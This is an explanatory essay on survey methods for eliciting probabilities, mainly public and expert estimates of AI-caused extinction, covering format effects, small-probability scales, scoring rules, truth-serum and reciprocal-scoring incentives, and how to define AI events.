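Pollsters have already tried probability questions in election polls. In an ordinary pre-election poll, people name the candidate they would vote for, and the firm uses a few other questions to judge who is likely to vote. Manski's *Probabilistic Polling* proposed asking instead for the percent chance that a person will vote, and the percent chance that they will choose each candidate if they do.

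Suppose a poll has three respondents. The first has a 90 per cent chance of voting and is certain to choose Smith. The second has a 50 per cent chance of voting and, if so, a 60 per cent chance of choosing Smith. The third has a 20 per cent chance of voting and will certainly choose Jones. Smith's expected votes are

0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2,

out of an expected turnout of 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6, so Smith should get 75 per cent. A firm that counted only people with at least an even chance of voting, and gave each to his or her preferred candidate, would report 100 per cent for Smith. With a thousand respondents the errors partly cancel, but the polls still treat waverers as either decided or absent.

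Adeline Delavande and Manski compared percentage and verbal questions during the 2008 presidential election. They put both to members of the American Life Panel, an internet panel run by the research institute RAND, seven times at two-week intervals before the vote. After the election the members reported what they had done. The two kinds of answer mostly ranked people in the same order, but adding the percentages to the verbal answers improved predictions of how people voted. The percentages were the better predictor in early August, but the verbal answers were better by late October. Using both was best throughout, and adding a person's earlier answers improved the prediction further. Almost all members who had leaned consistently towards or against Barack Obama voted accordingly.

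In 2012 RAND ran a public election poll that also asked for probabilities. About 3,500 panel members answered once a week, a seventh of them each day, so any movement came from people changing their minds, not from a new sample. The final figures put Obama a little over three points ahead of Mitt Romney, and he won by 3.9. The average of the national polls had him about one point ahead, and Gallup's last poll had Romney one point ahead. But this was one election, and the repeated interviews may have improved the forecast as much as the probability questions did.

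The next attempt was a similar poll in 2016 by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times, led by Arie Kapteyn, who had worked on RAND's. It put Donald Trump three points ahead in the national vote, which Hillary Clinton won by two. It was further from the national vote than most of its rivals, although many people remember it as the poll that predicted Trump's victory. The weighting was probably to blame. The New York Times found a 19-year-old man whose answers counted about thirty times as much as the average respondent's, and the poll's own team later blamed an excess of rural residents. Neither problem came from asking for percentages, but the poll did not encourage other firms to copy the format.

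Polling firms had little reason to adopt probability questions. Their reputations depend on the final poll before an election, when most voters have made up their minds and, on Delavande and Manski's evidence, the verbal question predicts at least as well. RAND's method also needed a standing panel, which costs more than a new sample for each poll. A new question would also have made the firms' results harder to compare with their earlier polls, as it would in AI polling. Some firms have partly adopted the approach, especially in Britain, where pollsters commonly ask people to rate how likely they are to vote from 0 to 10 and weight their answers accordingly.

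People don't have to make up their minds about AI by an election day, so respondents asked about AI in 2040 are in the position of voters in early August or earlier, when the percentages did best. But Delavande and Manski could check their respondents' answers within months, and answers about 2040 can't be checked until then.

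## Very small probabilities: why the format decides the answer

Election questions usually have answers near the middle of the scale, where an error of a few points matters little. The chance of human extinction might be 5 per cent or one in a million, and those two answers are only about five points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people for this probability in two formats, their typical answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

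### Two per cent, or 1 in 30 million

The survey accompanied the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 people estimated the chances of global disasters, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. About half were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute summarised the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The full working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, also covers the survey, in which 912 college graduates answered some of the same questions. Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, says the graduates were largely from the UK and the US. The institute recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to fill in questionnaires.

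The tournament's AI question named a date and defined the event, unlike most polls on the subject. It was about the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. When the graduates answered in per cent, their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

| Who answered, and how | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | Extinction by 2100 caused by AI |
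|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in per cent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, in per cent | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, in per cent | 5% | 2% |
| The same graduates, as "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The last row comes from a follow-up survey. The institute first showed the graduates ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of each disaster by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

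The median for AI fell from 2 per cent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30,000,000, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. The typical graduate in the first survey in effect considered extinction by AI 6,000 times as likely as being killed by lightning, while the typical graduate in the second considered it one-hundredth as likely.

The second set of answers is hard to take literally. The graduates' 1 in 15 million was meant to cover natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanoes, as well as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, superforecasters put the chance that a natural disaster alone will end humanity by 2100 at 0.0043 per cent, or about 1 in 23,000, which is about 650 times higher.

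The first set may be no more literal. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist. Pressed on whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15 per cent. Read literally, that is far more pessimistic than the experts' forecasts in the tournament. It makes more sense as a way of saying "not very likely" on a scale where 15 looks low.

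### Three explanations

The percentage scale may have pushed the first answers up. People who think in whole numbers have no option between 0 and 1 per cent, and someone who thinks extinction is barely possible may not want to say 0. As a commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out, in everyday life people mostly see percentages used for events with chances between 5 and 95 per cent, such as a party winning an election, and odds used for things like lottery wins. Some people may express the same view, "possible, but extremely unlikely", with very different numbers in the two formats.

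The format also affects how large a chance feels. People generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone trying to convey the same feeling of smallness would therefore have to choose a lower probability in the 1-in-X format. This may contribute to the 600,000-fold drop, but it seems unlikely to account for more than a small part of it.

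The ten examples could have pulled the second answers down. Both medians are just below the 1-in-10-million chance of a newborn becoming president, as one would expect if many people looked for the rarest event on the list and decided that extinction was rarer still. If the rarest example had been a 1-in-10,000 event, the same people might have answered 1 in 30,000.

Or perhaps most of the graduates had no settled belief to report, so the format shaped their answers. Small percentages don't mean the same thing to everyone. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, researchers told members of the public their ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer and asked what they would consider a high risk. The answers ranged from 0.5 to 60 per cent, and more than half of the people could not clearly explain their choice. Some called their own risk low simply because the number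 was small or near the bottom of the scale.

Economists have models of what people do when a number is hard to think about. In one class of models, described in *Cognitive uncertainty*, people start from some middling default and adjust only part of the way towards what they believe. Suppose the default is 50 per cent, and someone who believes the true chance is practically zero gives the default a weight of 4 per cent. The answer is then

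0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × 0 = 2 per cent,

which happens to be the median for AI. A little confusion is enough to produce a figure that newspapers would call alarming. In the second survey, the ten examples would have supplied a much lower default. The calculation doesn't show that this happened, and the 4 per cent is chosen to fit, but it does show how little distortion is needed at the bottom of a percentage scale.

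### A median can exaggerate the change

The factor of 600,000 compares medians, and a median can fall sharply when only some people change their answers. Suppose 60 people out of 100 say 2 per cent and 40 say 5 per cent. In the new format, the 60 switch to 1 in 30 million and the 40 don't change their answers. The median drops from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million, but the mean drops only from 3.2 to 2 per cent. The institute's medians show that at least half the graduates gave tiny answers the second time, but not that the mean fell by a similar factor.

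For a government comparing the cost of prevention with the expected number of deaths, the mean is more useful than the median, although a few careless answers can dominate it. Analysts also have to calculate it carefully. If three people say 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, the mean of their probabilities is about 3.4 per cent, but an analyst who averaged the denominators instead would report about 1 in 3.3 million. The median is 1 in 1,000. The answers alone don't determine which figure to put in a headline.

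### The experiment that would tell them apart

The institute changed the units and added the examples at the same time, so its two surveys cannot show which change mattered more. The 1-in-X question also always came second. Someone who has already answered 2 per cent and then sees the same question with a note about lightning may well conclude that the researchers thought the first answer was too high.

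A split-sample experiment would avoid these problems by giving each person only one version. It needs six:

| Examples shown | Answer in per cent | Answer as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| None | Version A | Version B |
| Ten, as rare as 1 in 10 million | Version C | Version D |
| Ten, none rarer than 1 in 100 | Version E | Version F |

The institute has answers to versions A and D from the same people. Comparing A with B would measure the effect of the units alone, and comparing A with C would measure the effect of rare examples alone. Versions E and F would show whether any list of examples lowers the answers or only a list of rare ones. The examples would have to be in the same units as the answer, so readers of version C would see the lightning example as 0.0003 per cent.

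Two commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about how such an experiment would turn out. One expected the units to matter even with very few examples. The other suspected that the rare examples were responsible for the effect and proposed comparisons close to C and F. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that the experiment would be interesting.

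With 300 people per version, the experiment would need 1,800 respondents, not many more than a typical national poll. Medians would compare the groups poorly, for the reason given above, so a better measure would be the share of people who put the probability above a fixed level, such as 1 in 1,000. With groups this size, a difference of more than about eight points in that share would be unlikely to be due to chance, and an effect even roughly the size of the institute's would be far larger.

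### What the institute did next

In a further survey, the institute removed the rarest events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number that remained, Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. This supports the second explanation for at least some of the graduates. Karger adds that they may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only mean that, their X stands for a phrase rather than an estimate, much like the "fifty-fifty" answers in other surveys.

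The institute has also tried to find out which format gives more accurate answers. It listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts as one of five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (the XPT is the tournament). In September 2024, Karger described a large experiment, led by a collaborator, Pavel Atanasov, that had collected forecasts from a few hundred people by then. Some formats seemed to give more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

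The experiment uses questions about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning. Karger demonstrated it on Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was lower than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez moved to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, but this one shows that an example can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate.

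Rodriguez objected that extinction is different, because nobody can look up its frequency. Karger agreed but suggested working up to it gradually, for example by asking about the chance of being killed by lightning fifty years from now, when technology may have changed the risk. This seems a reasonable way to choose a format, but it would not show that the format works for extinction, because examples of deaths from lightning and stings are more obviously relevant to other accidental deaths than to AI.

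The format might matter less to people who know more. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, so they at least did not limit themselves to whole percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, and that both were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. But by September 2024 the institute had not tried the 1-in-X question on either group. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters have limits with rare or unprecedented events.

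### Making room below 1 per cent

Medical researchers met the same problem earlier, because many of the risks they ask patients about are below 1 per cent. Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and their colleagues designed a scale from 0 to 100 per cent on which a picture of a magnifying glass enlarges the section between 0 and 1. Bruine de Bruin and two co-authors asked people how likely they were to catch and die of swine flu, then gave anyone who answered between 0 and 1 per cent a second question with finer options in that range. Fewer people then said zero, and the revised answers better predicted respondents' attitudes and what they said they did about the disease.

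This is good evidence that some zeros, and presumably some ones, are rounded from smaller numbers that people can report when the scale has finer options. But most people had heard a lot about flu, so the finer options helped them report a view they already had. For someone without a view, enlarging a section of the scale just adds more places to put a mark.

A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the chance by ten, makes even more room for very small probabilities. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* had to use one to compare a 2 per cent risk of death with the risks of the rest of the population, because many people's risks were too low to show on a linear scale. But the position of a mark also hints at how large the risk is. A 2 per cent risk is right at the bottom of a linear scale, but two-thirds of the way up a logarithmic scale that starts at 0.001 per cent.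 In the interviews about cancer risk, one member of the public was "quite happy" with a result because it was at the bottom of the scale, and might have reacted differently to a mark two-thirds of the way up.

### Disasters that people can insure against

Survey respondents also give high probabilities for rare disasters other than extinction. The economists Alexander Dietrich, Gernot Müller and Raphael Schoenle surveyed American households about costly climate disasters and found that people thought them quite probable in the near future. Media coverage raised the stated probability by up to 7 percentage points. These answers may be too high for the same reasons as the graduates' 2 per cent, but the increase is more informative because the people being compared answered the same question on the same scale.

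People's insurance purchases seem to suggest the opposite. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a meta-analysis, notes that relatively few people buy voluntary insurance against rare disasters, even when it costs less than the average payout. Some researchers conclude that people often treat a low probability as if it were zero. But people may also go uninsured because they expect the government to help after a flood, so a lack of insurance is weak evidence that they think a flood is less likely than they report.

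Answers in words also disagree with answers in per cent. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated from one survey that 66 per cent of American adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Its later survey, which asked for the percentage chance by 2100, is reported in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (the statement is a public warning from the Center for AI Safety). The median answer was 15 per cent and the mean 26. If opinion had not changed between the surveys, at least 16 per cent of adults would both call extinction "not at all likely" and give it a chance of 15 per cent or more. The two questions may have had different time limits, which could explain some of the contradiction, but many people may have meant "no" when they answered 15 per cent.

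### Consistent answers at the wrong level

Another possible test is whether people's answers for different periods fit together. In an online survey, 395 people gave the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, in random order. The medians were 1, 5 and 20 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, at h, the chance of extinction within T years would be

1 − (1 − h)^T.

The table shows what a constant yearly risk would imply for all three periods if it matched the median for one of them.

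| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answers | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Constant risk matching the 50-year answer | 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Constant risk matching the 100-year answer | 2.5% | 5% | 22.6% |
| Constant risk matching the 500-year answer | 2.2% | 4.4% | 20% |

The answers for 100 and 500 years roughly fit a constant risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year, but the 50-year answer is less than half what that risk implies. The answers are still consistent with each other, because the risk need not be constant. Together, the medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.02 per cent for the first 50 years, 0.08 per cent for the next 50 and 0.04 per cent after that. This pattern would fit the views of someone who expects the most dangerous technologies to arrive in the second half of the century. Another possible explanation is that people picked 1, 5 and 20 because they are popular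 round numbers in ascending order.

Even a perfect fit between the answers would not show that their overall level was right. If everyone divided all three answers by 600,000, they would fit together about as well as before. These checks can identify people who give a lower chance for 500 years than for 50, but not people whose answers are all too high by the same factor.

### What survives a change of format

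The format affects how people rank dangers less than it affects the probabilities they give. In the graduates' first survey, the median for AI was 40 per cent of the median for all causes. In the second it was 50 per cent, although both medians had fallen at least 600,000-fold. A pollster could have reported from either survey that the public thinks AI is a large part of the total danger. This information is lost if people choose the lowest number on the list for every risk, so the list of examples should extend well below the answers people are likely to give.

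Rankings can also show real disagreement. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters and the philosopher Toby Ord agree on the ratios between risks, though not on their size, but the figures in the same post support this only roughly. Both rank extinction by AI as more likely than extinction by nuclear war, and nuclear war above natural disasters, but Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters only about five times. They also rank engineered diseases differently. Ord considers them far more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider them less dangerous than nuclear war.

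In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. They may think the world is fragile in general, or they may just use higher numbers than other people. Dividing each person's AI estimate by their nuclear war estimate would remove much of the effect of some people using higher numbers. It would also remove the effect of people thinking the world is fragile, so the ratio should be published alongside the raw answers.

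A pollster who only wants a ranking does not need probabilities. Since December 2022, Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. In one of its reports, 24 per cent of the 300 Americans surveyed counted as aware, with a margin of error of about five points. Rethink Priorities (2024) put a similar question to 1,452 British adults. A ranking can mislead because AI can drop out of someone's top three when a war breaks out, even if they don't think AI has become safer.

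Probability questions, like concern scales, can measure changes over time if the format stays exactly the same, including the examples and their order. But an ordinary percentage scale would not show changes between probabilities below 1 per cent. If half the public lowered their estimate of the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, many of them would still answer 1 per cent.

Comparisons between groups can also mislead when probabilities are very small. Suppose graduates and non-graduates both put the chance at 1 in 10,000, but graduates type 0.01 per cent and non-graduates round up to 1 per cent. The survey would show a hundredfold difference in belief even though the groups agree. Asking about the risk from lightning on the same scale would help to detect this. If non-graduates also put that risk a hundred times higher than graduates do, the gap on AI probably comes from how the two groups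 use small numbers.

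## Questions whose answers cannot be checked in time

Researchers can check people's answers to a question about lightning against the number of people it kills, but they have no such figure for AI. Economists developed their methods for asking probability questions on subjects like inflation, which differs from "AI will destroy humanity" in almost every way that matters to those methods.

"Inflation over the next twelve months" has one meaning because statisticians publish an official figure every month. A year or so later, researchers can compare each forecast with the outcome and pay the people who came closest. "AI will destroy humanity" has no agreed meaning and usually no deadline, and if it came true, nobody would be alive to check the forecasts. When researchers do add a date, it is often 2100, which most adults alive today will not live to see.

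People can have beliefs about AI risks even when the outcome will not be known in time to check their answers. Someone may sincerely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and pollsters want to know that belief whether or not it is correct. But without a known outcome, researchers cannot reward careful answers in the usual way or find out how wrong the answers are.

### A formula that rewards honesty

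A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a stated probability according to what then happens. A common one is

score = 1 − (outcome − p)²,

where p is the stated probability as a fraction, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a woman believes there is a 20 per cent chance of rain tomorrow.

| She reports | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average score she should expect |
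|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 20 per cent | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 30 per cent | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50 per cent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column weights the two scores by her own belief. For an honest answer it is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84, and no other answer does better. In general, if she believes b and reports p, she should expect

1 − b(1 − b) − (b − p)².

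The term b(1 − b) is the measure of within-person uncertainty from the first section, and her answer doesn't affect it. Her answer affects only the last term, which is zero when she reports what she believes.

A quadratic scoring rule barely penalises small errors. Reporting a probability ten points away from what you believe lowers your expected score by only 0.01. If one of the graduates in the existential-risk survey believed that the chance of extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million, reporting 2 per cent would lower the expected score by about 0.0004, or less than half a cent on a $10 prize. Even if somebody could check the answer, the rule would give people almost no reason to choose carefully between those two numbers.

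When the question is about human extinction, the quadratic scoring rule rewards people for understating the risk. They can collect only if humanity survives, so the only score that matters to them is 1 − p², where p is the probability of extinction they state. This score is highest when p is zero. Someone who believes the risk is 20 per cent would score 0.96 for saying so and 1 for saying there is no risk. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes the same point about an adviser who must estimate the chance that the firm paying for the advice will go bankrupt.

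Even for less final events, a long delay is enough to undermine the incentive. If people discount the future by 5 per cent a year, $10 paid in 74 years is worth about 27 cents today. The woman would then gain only about two cents by reporting 20 per cent instead of 50.

### What paying for accuracy does

Most household surveys pay nothing for accuracy, even on subjects where they could. Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, tested whether paying for accuracy matters. They copied the main parts of the New York Fed's survey and randomly gave some people a flat fee and others a bonus of up to $10, which halved with each percentage point of error in their inflation forecast. They set the amounts so that both groups could expect to earn about the same.

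The average forecast was 6.1 per cent with the flat fee and 2.7 per cent with the bonus, which was much closer to what professional forecasters expected. People with a bonus also spent longer on the questions, disagreed less with one another, rounded less and gave forecasts that fitted their spending plans better. Some of the alarming answers in unpaid surveys therefore probably come from people who have not tried very hard. But Drobot and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which payment did not appear to change beliefs about recessions and unemployment, which are closer to what a pollster might ask about AI.

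Payment for a whole distribution is harder to design. In one version of the experiment, people divided points among bins, and their bonus was $10 times the share they put in the bin that turned out to be right. Someone who believes there is a 60 per cent chance of one bin and a 40 per cent chance of another can expect 10 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = $5.20 for an honest answer, but $6 for putting all the points in the more likely bin. A respondent who worked this out would hide the uncertainty the question is meant to measure. Drobot and colleagues acknowledge that their payments do not strictly reward honesty, but they wanted a scheme people could understand.

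Scoring rules that do strictly reward honesty can confuse people. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarised scoring rule, which turns the score from the formula above into the chance of winning a prize, here $8. They told students the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn, such as 8 in 10, and then asked for that chance, so the students only had to repeat the number.

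All the students heard that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning. Among those who also saw exactly how each answer would affect their chances, 41.5 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with 21.7 per cent among those who did not. The gap was wider when the right answer was not 50, at 52.8 per cent against 20.3, and students who saw the details tended to err towards 50. Several explained that an answer of 50 guaranteed a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any answer reduced the errors, but not to the level of the group without the details. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, a reanalysis of the same data, confirmed the tendency to err towards 50.

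Percent-chance questions already produce too many answers of 50%, so pollsters have good reason not to add the binarised payment rule, which encourages them. Most AI polls now take place online, where the rule seems to do no better than simply asking. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared simply asking with the binarised rule and another method that in theory rewards honest answers. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary by their research centre, both methods took people longer and neither improved accuracy. The binarised rule produced larger errors than simply asking, even among people who were good with numbers.

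Pollsters who cannot pay for accurate answers about an AI catastrophe therefore lose less than we would expect from the theory. They do lose the extra effort that Drobot and colleagues got with a simple bonus, and three ideas might make up for that loss.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers when nobody can know the truth. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the sample will choose each answer. Someone who chose answer k then scores

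ln(x_k ÷ y_k) + α × [x_1 ln(p_1 ÷ x_1) + x_2 ln(p_2 ÷ x_2) + …].

Here x is the share of the sample that chose an answer, y is the share that people typically predicted (the geometric mean of their predictions), p is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The first part is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The part in square brackets is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

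The incentive to answer honestly depends on people using their own views to predict other people's answers. Suppose a pollster asks whether the chance of some defined AI disaster is at least 10 per cent. Everybody knows that 40 per cent of people think yes if the public is worried and 10 per cent do if it is calm, and at first each case seems equally likely. Someone who thinks yes can treat her own view as evidence that the public is worried. By Bayes' rule, she puts the chance of a worried public at 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 per cent, so she predicts that 34 per cent will say yes. Someone who thinks no puts that chance at 40 per cent and predicts that 22 per cent will say yes.

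If everyone answers honestly and the public is worried, 40 per cent say yes while the typical prediction is about 26 per cent. A yes then scores ln(40 ÷ 26.2) = 0.42. The table gives the first part of the score for each answer, followed by the average that each kind of person should expect.

| Answer | Worried public | Calm public | Expected by someone who thinks yes | Expected by someone who thinks no |
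|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| No | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Each person does best by telling the truth, because each thinks their own opinion is more common than other people realise. But this works only if the others are also honest and people reason about the public in roughly the way the example assumes. Under a proper scoring rule, each person does best by being honest whatever the others do.

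There is some evidence that the Bayesian truth serum works in practice. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented ones. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found that the method also made answers more honest in large online surveys where they knew what the distribution of honest answers should be.

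These tests measure whether people lie about things they know. Someone who has never thought about human extinction has no considered view to hide, and the serum would reward their honest guess as much as a considered view. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak, and did not yet recommend using them in policy. Most of the methods are also too complicated to explain to respondents, so a pollster would have to ask the public to trust a formula that few people could check.

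### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring is easier to explain. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests randomly dividing skilled forecasters into teams and rewarding each team for predicting the other's median forecast. Forecasters learn their results within days, even if the forecast is for 2100. If the other team is thinking hard about the question, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

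But a team could also do well if both sides settled on an easy answer such as 50 per cent. Karger and colleagues propose ground rules to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They also want to trust the method only as far as it helps predict things researchers can check.

Lehmann describes an earlier experiment by Karger and others that randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups for ten forecasting tasks. One group got no reward for accuracy, another was paid for how close its forecasts came to the actual outcomes, and the third for how close they came to the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. Both rewarded groups were clearly more accurate than the unrewarded one, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. But Lehmann points out that the ordinary participants were predicting the forecasts of people they probably regarded as better forecasters. Two equally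 matched groups predicting each other's forecasts might behave differently.

The 2022 existential-risk tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4 per cent, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7 per cent. For experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The suggested explanation is that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts also understand their arguments better, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates.

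Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If most forecasters say about 1 per cent, someone who believes 30 per cent may guess that the others will say 15, and will guess badly for that reason alone. The result would look the same whether the true risk were high or low.

Reciprocal scoring is even less suitable for an opinion poll. If a pollster pays members of the public to match superforecasters' estimates, someone who believes there is a 30 per cent chance of extinction, but knows that superforecasters put it below 1 per cent, has an incentive to answer below 1 per cent. The pollster would then record that person's knowledge of the superforecasters' view as the person's own belief.

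### Questions about next year

The remaining substitute is to ask about earlier events that can be checked and have some connection to the distant one. Karger and colleagues call these early-warning indicators. For a scenario in which AI causes major upheaval in office jobs by about 2040, experts nominated indicators in 2015 that they thought would be closely related to the outcome but not to one another, so that each would add new information.

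The answers to short-term questions may provide little evidence about whose long-term forecast to trust. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of some indicator appearing by 2028 at 60 per cent, and a pessimist puts it at 80. If it appears, an observer who had trusted both equally should give the pessimist a 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 57 per cent chance of being the better forecaster, up from 50. It would take many independent indicators to settle the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were similarly accurate on the short-term questions, which gave little reason to prefer either group's forecast of extinction by AI.

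In a poll of the public, near-term questions can show how people use numbers. If respondents give ten possible AI developments an average chance of 40 per cent within a year and only one happens, the pollster has good reason to suspect that their 10 per cent estimate for a disaster is also too high. But dividing that estimate by four would not reliably correct it, because people may exaggerate the chance of a catastrophe much more, or much less, than the chance of a new product.

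### An expert panel's forecast of itself

The Forecasting Research Institute used a substitute of this kind with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each one. In 2025 the institute reported these predictions as probabilities and had to correct the wording.

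A predicted share of votes can be far from the probability behind it. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 20 per cent. She expects 85 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15 per cent to choose "rapid" mistakenly if it does not. The share she should expect is

0.20 × 85 + 0.80 × 15 = 29 per cent.

An expert certain that progress would not be rapid would still answer 15, and one certain that it would be rapid would answer 85. Reporting these answers as probabilities makes everyone look less sure than they are. The expert's 29 is the best answer only because the institute scored forecasts by squared error, which rewards the probability-weighted average of the possible results. If it had used absolute error, she should have answered 15, the most likely result.

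One panel member, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. The institute had also asked a sample of the public the same question, and they are unlikely to have understood it better.

The institute asked in this way because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, so a plain probability might never be scored, whereas anyone can count votes. It also trusts a panel's judgement more than one expert's. These are reasonable arguments for adding the question about votes, but not for dropping the one about probability. A pollster surveying the public should ask directly for the chance of an event. A question about what other people will say can come afterwards, under its own heading, and the pollster should never report the answer as the respondent's own forecast.

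### What counts as the event

The three scenarios were also open to different interpretations. One critic thought that even the slow one assumed so much progress that its chance was well below 1 in 1,000. A member of the institute's team replied that some panellists thought it had already come true. The team had written three and a half pages of description, but each scenario combined many abilities, from writing software to making coffee, and readers could weigh these abilities differently.

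A usable definition of an AI event has to state what must happen, how much AI must contribute, by what date, and who will decide in doubtful cases. For example, in their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. This definition separates what AI can do from what companies will want to do. AI Impacts also had test respondents talk aloud about what they thought the questions meant, which is an easy way to find ambiguous wording before thousands of people answer.

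Wording can affect answers even when terms are carefully defined. When the researchers forecast when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, their combined answers reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047. For every *occupation*, they reached it in 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. The people who answered about occupations had first considered lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of the hardest cases.

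Extinction questions showed a smaller but stranger effect. Each researcher got one of three versions:

- 47 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.
- 41 per cent did so when the question added a limit of a hundred years.
- 51 per cent did so when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause.

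The estimate was lower for the shorter period, as it should be. But the last figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The four-point difference could be due to chance, since different people answered each version. People also usually overestimate probabilities when a question gives them a story to imagine, which would make the last figure higher.

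A pollster can avoid the worst problem by asking about a disaster that leaves survivors. For example, the pollster could ask for the chance that, before 2036, AI systems acting against their operators' instructions will cause at least a million deaths within twelve months. Governments and newspapers would still exist to count the dead, although they might disagree about whether AI was to blame. However, a respondent could reasonably give a very different number for the chance of extinction.

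### Fixing the year or fixing the chance

Researchers can ask people when they expect an event by naming years and asking for the probability that it happens by each one, or by naming probabilities and asking for the years. The answers should agree, since both describe how the same probability rises over time. But among AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the estimated date for machines doing every task was twice as far away when the question named years as when it named probabilities.

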